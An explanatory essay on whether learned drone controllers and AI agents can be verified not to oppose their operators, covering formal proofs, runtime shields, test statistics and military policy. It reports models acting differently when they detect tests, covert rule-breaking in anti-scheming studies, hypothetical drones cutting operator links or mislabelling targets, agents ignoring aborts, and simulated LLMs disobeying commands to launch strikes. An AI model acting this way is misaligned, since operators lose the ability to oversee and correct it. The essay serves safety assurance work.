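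Designers may also have trouble recognising which situations count as opportunities. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. Its training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test runs of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it gathered fewer apples than it could have. Only the length of the run had changed. Similarly, a drone trained on short sorties might never have run out of approved targets. On a longer sortie, it could destroy them all and, for the first time, have only vetoed sites left to gain from.

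*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) found something similar in a single-agent navigation task, where the agent could behave neutrally indefinitely because nothing forced it to reveal its leanings. It suggests adding other agents, so that competition and negotiation make neutrality harder to maintain. For a drone, this would mean adding simulated operators who disagree with it, delay it and call off its best targets.

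Such tests are still needed when the intended goal is harmless because, as *The Veto Variable* points out, the incentive to avoid a human veto comes from whatever goal the agent has actually acquired.

### What would settle the question

Experiments show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but they give little evidence of how often. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce it. They would like researchers to measure what fraction of the features that stay constant in training cause trouble when they change, and whether larger models do better or worse.

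To test neutrality, researchers could train many controllers with a reward that everyone agrees is right, varying the network's architecture, the seed, the order of training, and how often training includes a chance to gain by opposing the operator. They would exclude some kinds of these opportunities from training. For instance, the controllers might learn to leave the radio tower alone, and then face a ridge that blocks the signal or a switch that turns off their own receiver. Researchers should attribute a failure to a wrong goal only if the controller still flies and hunts competently. They should also write down their predictions beforehand, using a model like Brown and Young's.

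If controllers that had learned to spare the tower also ignored the ridge and the switch, whatever their seed or architecture, that would be good evidence that the right reward can produce a general habit of neutral conduct. If each new kind of opportunity brought new failures, designers would again have to list them one at a time. In either case, accurate predictions would help designers avoid training histories that produce bad goals.

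Such a study has to be large because some failures appear only with rare random seeds. To be 95% confident that fewer than one training run in 500 goes wrong, researchers need about 1,500 runs without a failure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze takes about 40 minutes of graphics-processor time per run, so 1,500 runs would take a manageable 1,000 hours. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours per agent, which would bring the total to 45,000 hours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider experiments of this kind infeasible for the largest models, so evidence about those models would have to come from trends across smaller ones or from reading the goal directly from the network.

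## What proofs, runtime limits and tests can establish

Training a controller 1,500 times shows how often a training method goes wrong, but drone operators have to rely on one trained network. They can try to prove something about that network, restrict what it can do, test it, or look inside it for its goal.

### Proving something about a network

Formal verification of a network $N$ usually means proving a statement of the form

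$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad N(x)\in Y$$

where $X$ is a region of inputs and $Y$ is the set of outputs that would be acceptable there. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved statements like this about a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers (the distance to another aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds) and gives a score to each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The lowest score wins.

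One property covers a head-on approach. $X$ contains every case in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead and pointing almost straight back, with both aircraft flying at more than about 960 feet per second. $Y$ contains every output in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this property for all 42 networks they checked, in just under eight hours of computing. The proof covers every input in $X$, whereas the 1.5 million simulated encounters run in earlier certification work could have missed errors between the points tested.

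The solver did not prove every property. It ran out of time on one that covered nearly the whole range of inputs, and it found a real inconsistency in another network, which the researchers planned to retrain. They had also expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the mistake was in the property. An overly strict property like this one produces counterexamples that people can examine, but the solver can prove an overly weak one without revealing the mistake.

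### Why checking is expensive

The hidden units in these networks are ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. If we knew which units were passing numbers on, the network's calculation would be linear and easy to check. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible combinations of active and inactive units, or about $2\times10^{90}$, so a verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

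The leading tools do this by calculating bounds and splitting the problem when the bounds are too loose. Suppose a tiny network computes a firing score from one input $x$ between 0 and 1,

$$y=\max(0,\,2x-1)+\max(0,\,1-x)$$

and the weapon fires if $y$ exceeds 1.5. Each term can reach 1, so the crude bound is 2, which proves nothing. Now split at $x=0.5$. In the lower half the first term is always 0 and the second is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. In the upper half the terms are at most 1 and 0.5, so $y$ is at most 1.5. The weapon never fires, and it took two cases to prove it. A harder network might take millions.

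Katz and colleagues proved that no clever trick is likely to remove this cost in general. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can check a condition:

$$1-\max(0,\,1-(A+B+C))$$

This is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up the results for $n$ conditions gives $n$ only if every condition holds, so determining whether the network can output $n$ is the same as solving the puzzle. (Extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds a solution quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. For the drone, confirming a counterexample takes a single run of the network,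 but proving that none exists can take impractically long.

### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the properties checked on the largest were very narrow.

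| Problem set | Parameters | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when someone slightly alters a given picture |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advisory is right throughout stated regions of five inputs |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | The controller stays safe from every state in a bounded space |

The bottom row is closest to what an operator wants, but its networks are tiny. The 94% figure can't be assumed to apply to other networks, because researchers chose the problems to suit a contest. On six image classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

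The tools also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They would like each tool eventually to produce a proof that separate software can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the hardware rounds numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can change from one machine to another. Designers can deal with this by proving that a property holds with some margin.

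### Which parts of neutrality have a provable form

"Does not oppose its creators" is a claim about the world that specifies neither $X$ nor $Y$, but designers can extract parts of it that specify both.

| What the operator wants | A property that someone could prove | How the drone could still oppose the operator |
|---|---|---|
| It obeys vetoes | While the veto input is on, the firing score stays below the threshold | It avoids receiving the veto |
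| It keeps listening | No input in the stated range produces the command "receiver off" | It flies behind a ridge |
| It stays in radio range | From every state in range, its next move keeps it in range | The map of radio coverage is wrong |
| It reports honestly | Whenever its classifier outputs "decoy", so does its report | The classifier has learned to call decoys missile sites |

Staying in radio range is the most interesting of these, because one proof can cover a sortie of any length. Let $S$ be the set of states in which the drone has a signal, $\pi$ its policy, and $f$ a model that gives the next state. If

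$$\text{for every } s\in S,\quad f(s,\pi(s))\in S$$

then a drone that starts in range is still in range after one step, so the same statement applies to its second step, and so on. The competition's safety certificates work this way, with the controller and the model of its surroundings joined into a single network for the verifier. Their states consist of two to six numbers. A drone needs twelve just for its position, velocity, orientation and rotation, before the model includes any hills or jammers.

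A drone with a memory is harder to verify because its response depends on what it has seen earlier. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) address this by training a network with memory and then building a simpler controller that imitates it, with a fixed number of memory states. If the controller has 20 memory states and the environment has 10,000 states, there are at most 200,000 combinations, and standard software can calculate the probability of ever reaching a particular one, such as firing after a veto. That probability applies only to the simpler controller, so operators would have to fly the drone with that controller instead of the original network. The calculation also requires a complete model of the environment. A more robust version takes the worst result over a finite set of models, which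 helps if the real environment is in the set.

### What undecidability rules out

Hudák and colleagues mention that finding the best controller for such problems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm always finishes with the right answer. People sometimes cite a related result, Rice's theorem of 1953, to argue that nobody can ever verify an AI's alignment. The theorem is that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

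No checker can determine, for every drone control program, whether it would ever fire on the drone's operator. Suppose such a checker existed. For any harmless program P, we could write a controller that runs P to the end and then fires on the operator. This controller would fire on the operator exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine for every P whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

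Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed network on bounded inputs, because the network performs a set number of operations and stops. An ACAS Xu network with five 32-bit inputs has at most $2^{160}$ possible inputs, about $1.5\times10^{48}$. Someone with unlimited time could try them all, so the network's properties are decidable, although checking them takes a lot of computation. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", as verification tools do when they run out of time.

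The theorem matters more for agents that write and run programs, such as those built on language models. No checker can give the right answer for every program such an agent might write. The agent's creators could still block any program that the checker fails to clear, but this would also block some harmless ones.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo and colleagues (2025) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and guaranteeing that those systems always halt. This would make alignment a feature of the architecture instead of something to look for afterwards.

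A trained network consists of multiplications, additions and ReLUs, none of which is aligned or misaligned by itself. Larger parts can each follow their own rule and still fail when combined. Suppose a drone's navigation module may choose any route, and its firing module provably holds fire whenever a veto is arriving. If the navigation module prefers routes behind ridges that block the veto signal, the drone can fire despite a veto without either module breaking its rule. So the proposal also needs rules for the parts that keep the whole system aligned, and someone has to find them. The guarantee of halting is useful but modest, since a drone that always stops within an hour could still cut its link before then.

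### A shield, step by step

Runtime assurance leaves the network alone and checks its actions. Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, built shields for a simulated satellite that photographs targets on Earth. Every three minutes its policy picks one of four modes: charging, slowing its reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn the satellite), or using one of two imaging modes. The shield works as follows:

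1. The designers write the safety rule, which is that the battery never falls below 20% and the wheels never exceed 80% of their top speed.
2. They divide the possible combinations of battery charge, wheel speed and rotation into 100 states.
3. For each state and mode they run 10,000 simulations, which makes 4 million in all, and count where the satellite ends up.
4. They mark a mode as unsafe in a given state if it leads to a violation too often, here 5% of the time or more.
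5. In flight, the shield looks up each mode the policy picks. It lets a safe one through and replaces an unsafe one.

For instance, if imaging from a certain low-battery state broke the rule in 700 of the 10,000 simulations, the shield would block imaging in that state. Reed and colleagues tested three versions that look different distances ahead, running 1,000 simulated missions for each entry.

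| Training | Shield in use | Completes the task | Breaks the safety rule | Overrides in a successful 90-step mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safety rule | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | None |
| Without the safety rule | Yes | 79–82% | 0.2–0.6% | 13–14 |
| With the safety rule | No | 90.9% | 11.7% | None |
| With the safety rule | Yes | 85–86% | 0.4–0.9% | About 4 |
| With the safety rule and the shield | Yes | 73–75% | 0.2–1.2% | 47–49 |

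The shields nearly eliminated violations even for a policy that had learned nothing about safety. But a policy that trained with the shield running learned to rely on it, and the shield replaced about half of its choices (bottom row). Designers who want both a well-behaved drone and a shield should probably train the drone without the shield and add the shield afterwards.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. A 5% allowance at every step would permit a violation in up to $1-0.95^{90}$, or 99%, of 90-step missions. Reed and colleagues had to allow some risk because no action ever met the standard of a stricter kind of shield that allows none. They also acknowledge that the guarantee holds for their 100-state model, whose probabilities come from a simulator. They tested the shields in the same simulator, so the low violation rates don't show whether the simulator matches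 a real satellite.

A drone's most valuable shield would need much less prediction. It could be a lock that releases the weapon only when a valid, signed "go" for that particular target has arrived in the past 30 seconds. The lock would check a signature and a clock, without needing a model of the world. It would also remove the advantage that Hamilton's drone gained from silencing its operator.

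The lock covers only the weapon, so the drone could still fly into the tower. It could also get a "go" by describing a school as a missile site. The lock must run on hardware the agent can't alter, which is easy for a small flight controller but harder for a capable language-model agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also started out behind controls.

### How much a clean test record proves

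Suppose a drone acts against its operator with probability $p$ on each sortie, independently of the others. The chance that it passes $n$ sorties in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To get a 95% upper bound on $p$, find the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 sorties without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and a claim that it is below one in a million requires 3 million. At an hour each, those 3 million sorties would take a single drone 342 years. If one sortie fails, the number required rises to about 4.7 million. The 1.5 million encounters in the ACAS work would support a bound of 2 in a million at best.

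Simulation makes these numbers practical, but only independent sorties drawn from the conditions of real use count toward the rule. A frozen policy without randomness does the same thing every time it is run on the same scenario, so running 300 scenarios 10,000 times each still gives 300 trials and a bound of 1%.

An adversary can make test results more misleading than careless counting can. Suppose jamming occurs in one test sortie in 10,000, and the drone passes all 3 million. Only 300 of those sorties included jamming, so the failure rate under jamming could be as high as 1%. If the enemy then jams half of all real sorties, the overall failure rate could be 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the bound the testers reported. The testers can reduce this gap by including far more jammed sorties than they expect in deployment, but they can do this only for conditions they have thought of.

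Further learning resets the count, so a drone that updates daily would need its 3 million sorties every day.

### Agents that recognise a test

The rule also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked language models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This ability would be a problem only if it changed how the agent behaved.

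In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that believing they were in a test made models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The researchers trained o3 to avoid such actions, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, so some of the improvement may disappear in deployment. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and newer models may well be better at spotting tests.

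Suppose an agent recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then only 30,000 of 3 million trials without a failure are informative about its behaviour when it detects no test, and the bound on its failure rate there weakens from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the record gives no such bound. Even a controller trained from scratch can react to anything that distinguishes a simulator from the field, such as sensor noise that is too regular. Testers can look for such differences by checking whether a simple classifier can separate simulated data from recorded real data. If it can, the drone's network could also learn to tell them apart.

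### Looking for the goal inside the network

If someone could read a network's goal directly, they could check it without having to catch the network misbehaving. The clearest results so far come from small game-playing agents. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) identified which objects on the screen raised or lowered a CoinRun agent's estimate of its future reward. They then edited the network to make the agent blind to particular hazards, and the agent failed at those hazards more often.

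In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini and colleagues (2023) examined an agent from the cheese maze that Langosco and colleagues had used to study goal misgeneralisation. They found 11 channels in its network that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the agent went by changing the activity in these channels. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They could read from its internal activity where it planned to push the boxes, and it often followed a different plan when they altered that activity.

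These experiments show that a network trained by reward can contain something like a target or a plan, and that researchers can sometimes find it and change it. To establish neutrality, though, an inspector has to show that an influence is absent. Finding 11 channels that track the cheese doesn't rule out another influence that matters only in mazes nobody has tried, and the cheese network did also respond to the corner. The researchers also knew what to look for, whereas nobody knows in advance what a drone's hidden interest in staying airborne would look like.

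*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind test at Anthropic that came closer to the real problem. Researchers trained a language model to exploit the known errors of reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded by inspecting the model's internals, searching its training data and asking it probing questions. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is good evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps, but the teams knew there was something to find. An inspector who finds nothing in a drone can't know whether there was anything to find.

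### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests and inspection will never be enough for very capable systems and that engineers should aim for proofs about effects in the world. In their approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The satellite shield is a small example of this approach, with a 100-state world model and a rule about batteries and wheels as its specification.

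Proofs are attractive mainly because they don't depend on the agent's goals. A proof that covers every action the system can take holds even if the agent recognises tests or has a thoroughly wrong goal. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could use untrusted AI systems to search for proofs. The recent competition gives this some support. Its second-placed tool, vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, and Ladner and colleagues report that its creators built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

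Critics concentrate on the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof is about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would need far more detailed models and measurements than anyone has. Some arithmetic shows how quickly small errors add up. Suppose a proof limits the chance of failure in the model to $\varepsilon$, and at every step the model's probabilities differ from the real ones by at most $\delta$. Over $T$ steps, the real chance of failure is at most

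$$\varepsilon+T\delta$$

If the proof is flawless ($\varepsilon=0$), the model's error is one part in 1,000 at each step, and a sortie lasts 200 steps, the guarantee is that the drone fails on at most 20% of sorties. To guarantee at most one failure in a million sorties, the model would have to be accurate to 5 parts in a billion at every step.

Supporters can answer that a model can be left vague on purpose. Instead of predicting the wind, it can allow any wind up to a stated speed, and the proof then holds for all of them. But if a model allows the operator to believe or do anything, it will rarely be possible to prove that the drone doesn't deceive them, and a narrower model has to predict how a person will respond. The approach therefore suits rules about altitude, fuel and weapon locks much better than rules about honesty.

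### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No method covers everything, so engineers combine methods in assurance cases, also called safety cases. Safety-critical industries have long used these. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contributes to a newer debate about safety cases for the most capable AI systems.

A case for the drone might rest on four claims:

- The weapon can't fire without a valid "go". Engineers can inspect the lock and prove that its logic is right.
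- The drone doesn't attack the operator or the radio tower by other means. A shield on its route supports this, as far as the map is accurate.
- Its behaviour in use matches its behaviour in tests. The policy is frozen, and testers have looked for signs that the network can tell the two apart.
- It doesn't mislead the operator about targets. Test records and internal inspection support this, along with a second sensor that the drone doesn't control.

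If the argument needs all four claims and the reviewers have a 1% doubt about each, their total doubt could reach 4%. In practice the doubts will differ greatly. Reviewers might put their doubt about the lock at one in 100,000 and their doubt about the honesty claim at one in 20. Further work on the lock would then make almost no difference to the total. The second sensor might reduce it more, because it lets the operator check a report without trusting the network that wrote it.

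## What a military could verify about an agent it fields

Militaries call several different kinds of machine autonomous, and the evidence a safety case needs depends on which kind they plan to field. A scripted drone follows rules that programmers wrote in advance, including what to do when it loses contact. Sahoo (2026) points out in *The Controllability Trap* that a drone following waypoints cannot misinterpret an instruction. A planner built on a language model can, because it reads orders in ordinary language before it proposes targets or assigns aircraft. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has a narrower job, such as flying a fighter in a dogfight, and learns it by practicing in simulation.

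### Flight trials of learned agents

Scripted and remotely piloted drones are common in war, but the public evidence about reinforcement learning in combat aircraft comes from trials. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a simulated dogfighting contest called AlphaDogfight. Heron Systems' agent, trained by deep reinforcement learning, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights, though it had perfect information about his position.

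DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA and the Air Force announced in April 2024 that machine-learning agents had flown it in dogfights against a crewed F-16 the previous September. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but the Air Force said they had not needed to during the dogfights. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

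Saab and the German company Helsing tested Helsing's agent, Centaur, on a Gripen E fighter in Sweden, in three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Helsing trains Centaur by reinforcement learning in simulation. According to Saab, the pilot handed control to Centaur, which manoeuvred against opponents beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. A real Gripen D played the opponent on the last flight. As in the X-62A, a pilot was on board throughout, so the trials provide little evidence about how an armed agent would behave after losing contact with everyone.

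The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Two prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in 2025. In War on the Rocks, a test pilot describes the first live flight of one of these aircraft with the autonomy software that all variants share. The agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed within a mapped area. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot commanded it onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision. It isn't clear how much of this software comes from reinforcement learning, so the turn isn't evidence against that method in particular.

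Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon's new four-star headquarters for drones and robotics is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

### What an enemy adds to the problem

An enemy can search for the situations in which an agent fails and then create them. Researchers have tried this in games by training one agent, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat another agent whose network stays frozen. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary to block a runner in simulated contests between humanoid figures. It learned instead to collapse on the ground in an odd posture, and the runner often fell over at the sight of it.

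The weakness also exists in agents that play far better than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, at superhuman settings. The adversary played Go badly by ordinary standards, but it lured KataGo into letting a large ring of stones be captured. The trick also worked on other Go programs without further training, and a strong amateur who learned it beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained adversaries overcame all three.

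The attackers could play KataGo millions of times, whereas an enemy would have to obtain a copy of the drone's network, perhaps from a crashed drone, and simulate the drone's sensors well enough to practise against it. But KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not reveal its weakness, and testing a drone against friendly pilots who imitate the enemy might not reveal the drone's weaknesses either. Testers may also need to train adversaries to beat it.

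Realistic data is scarce too. Even if all 21 X-62A flights had used the same software and none had failed, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 13%, and the software actually kept changing. Simulation can supply millions more flights, but Camacho (2026) warns in *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems* of "functional insufficiencies", in which the sensors, software and network all work as designed but the result is still unsafe. This often happens when real conditions differ from those in development, and running more simulated flights can't reveal the problem if the simulator has the wrong conditions.

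Jamming may prevent an operator from correcting an agent just when it meets something unfamiliar. Retraining the network to fix one fault may also change its behaviour in unrelated situations. If ten test aircraft each fly twice a day and engineers issue new software every two weeks, each version gets 280 test sorties. Even if all 280 are free of failures, they support an upper bound of only about 1 failure in 93 sorties, at 95% confidence.

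### What the Pentagon's rules require

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits such weapons if their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person therefore need not approve each strike, and may exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area, time and types of target.

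The directive's requirements address many of the difficulties above:

- Hardware and software must go through rigorous verification and realistic testing, including analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour.
- Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against adaptive adversaries using realistic countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.
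- Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Later changes must undergo suitable testing to ensure that critical safety features still work.

Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon using new data. This is sensible when enemies adapt, but each rapid change leaves less time for the tests the directive also requires.

Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including certain supervised defences against incoming attacks and any semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets an operator has selected. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. A law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days. According to Breaking Defense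 (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, so it is hard to judge how demanding it is in practice.

The directive requires officials to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It gives no number for what is acceptable and does not require a guarantee of neutral conduct. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. This definition covers a drone that attacks its own operator for any reason, but not one that deceives its operator without using force.

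The rules may have changed since 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where "controllable" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. If a drone's creators discovered a dangerous flaw after delivery, they would therefore have to persuade the government to ground the drone.

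Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the directive's review process into law. The draft would also require supervision by operators, ways to terminate an attack, and a repository of failures and near misses. The House version was less specific, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law. The Pentagon had proposed cutting the budget of its operational test office by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would give that office more to check.

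British policy starts from a similar principle but is somewhat stricter about people's role. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and rules out developing fully autonomous ones. People can supervise the weapon live or set its limits in advance, so in practice the British and American rules might permit much the same aircraft. NATO's 2021 principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they include no comparable approval procedure.

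### Four claims about an autonomous wingman

Suppose an air force wants a frozen, learned policy to fly an uncrewed wingman alongside a crewed fighter. Its commanders want to be sure of four things.

| Claim | Method | Evidence | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot release a weapon without an authenticated command | A lock outside the network | Proof of the lock's logic, and attempts to forge commands or bypass the lock | Close to certainty about the lock itself |
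| It stays inside a boundary | A monitor that takes over in time to turn back | Proof for a model of the aircraft, plus flight tests of turning and navigation | A proof that depends on the position data and the model |
| It obeys an abort within a set time | A stop circuit that bypasses the network, plus a timeout for lost contact | Worst-case timing analysis and timed aborts in flight | Strong once an order arrives or the signal stops |
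| It will never act against its own side | No single method covers this | Tests, trained adversaries, inspection of the network and its service record | A statistical bound on the behaviours testers looked for |

**Weapon release.** The lock could have five yes-or-no inputs: a command has arrived, its signature is valid, it names this target, it is less than 30 seconds old, and it has not been used before. Only one of the 32 combinations should open the lock, so engineers can check them all. If the signature contains a 128-bit code, an enemy making a million guesses per second for ten hours would have about a 1 in 10²⁸ chance of guessing it. Theft of the secret key or a wiring fault that bypasses the lock is far more likely, and neither depends on what the network learned.

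A lock that requires a fresh command for each target also makes the wingman semi-autonomous under the directive, so it would not need the senior review. But jamming would then stop it from firing, so a commander might prefer to authorise attacks on any air-defence radar in a valley for the next 20 minutes. The proof about the lock would still hold, but the network would now choose the targets, and reviewers would need evidence about how well it chooses them. The directive treats a wingman used this way as autonomous, because a general class of targets doesn't count as a specific group that an operator has selected.

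**Boundary.** A jet can't stop at a line, so the monitor has to intervene early. An aircraft flying at speed $v$ and banked at angle $\phi$ has a turning radius of

$$R=\frac{v^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, $R$ is about 3.7 km. If the wingman heads straight for the boundary, it needs that distance to turn parallel to it. A 20-metre-per-second tailwind pushes it another 460 metres during the turn, a half-second delay adds 125 metres, and the designers might allow 50 metres for navigation error. The monitor must therefore take over at least 4.3 km before the boundary, whatever the network wants to do.

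The proof holds only if these numbers are accurate. An enemy who falsifies the satellite navigation signal by 5 km can send the wingman over the line while the monitor reports no problem. A second navigation source, such as inertial sensors or terrain matching, would help. Narrow areas cause a different problem, because a jet that needs 7.4 km to reverse course at this speed and bank can't safely patrol a 5 km corridor.

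**Abort.** Engineers can route an abort order around the learned policy to a simple autopilot that turns the aircraft away and disables its weapons. They can then calculate the longest possible delay between the order's arrival and the turn. Testers should time the aircraft's response, because a capable agent might acknowledge an order and carry on. Sahoo illustrates this with an invented scenario in which a surveillance drone acknowledges an instruction to ignore a false target but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from it. An abort can't recall a missile that the aircraft has already fired.

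A stop circuit can't act on an order that never arrives. To handle this, designers can have the operator's station send a signed "continue" message every second and make the wingman abort when five in a row are missing. If the stop circuit needs another half-second, the wingman turns back about 5.5 seconds after the last message it received. With this design, a drone like Hamilton's would end its own attack by cutting the link.

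The timeout makes the wingman easier for an enemy to stop. If each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, the wingman will miss five in a row and abort in about 3% of one-hour sorties. If jamming raises the loss to 50%, it will abort after about a minute on average. Lengthening the timeout reduces false aborts but leaves the wingman outside human control for longer. Commanders have to decide how much of each risk to accept, however well the network is trained.

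The final claim, that the agent won't harm its own side, is much broader than the first three. An autonomous wingman can obey its weapon lock, boundary and abort system and still collide with a friendly jet, reveal its position by radio or give false reports. It can also attack its own side by mistake. Suppose it leaves friendly aircraft alone in 99.9% of encounters and meets 20 on each sortie. It will target a friendly aircraft on about 2% of sorties. If a person approves every strike and catches nine in ten of these mistakes, a fleet that flies 1,000 sorties a day will still attack a friendly aircraft about twice a day.

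Language-model planners may act against their commanders in other ways. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a simulation study of twelve language models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. This result is a good reason to give planners no direct access to weapons, but it is little evidence about a controller trained only to fly.

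Testers can list ways in which the wingman might act against its own side, train adversaries to provoke them and bound how often they happen. But a claim that the wingman will never act against its own side also covers ways the testers didn't list. An honest safety case would instead make narrower claims, such as that the wingman keeps at least 500 metres from friendly aircraft whose positions it receives, and give a failure rate for each.

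### A thousand sorties a day

An agent with a clean test record can still fail often once a military flies it in large numbers. After $n$ sorties without a failure, the military can conclude only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. A clean record of 3,000 sorties still allows a rate of one failure in 1,000, which could mean one failure a day for a fleet that flies 1,000 sorties a day.

| Clean test sorties | Failure rate still possible | What a fleet flying 1,000 sorties a day could see |
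|---|---|---|
| 280 | 1 in 93 | 11 failures a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 10 days |
| 1.1 million | 1 in 365,000 | 1 a year |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true numbers may be far lower. But the failures may also come all at once. Every wingman carries the same network, so a jamming pattern that confuses one could confuse every other wingman in the area. An average of one failure a day could mean 999 days with none and then 1,000 on a single day. Commanders could recover from occasional losses far more easily than from 1,000 in a day, and could reduce the risk of simultaneous failures by giving different squadrons separately trained networks.

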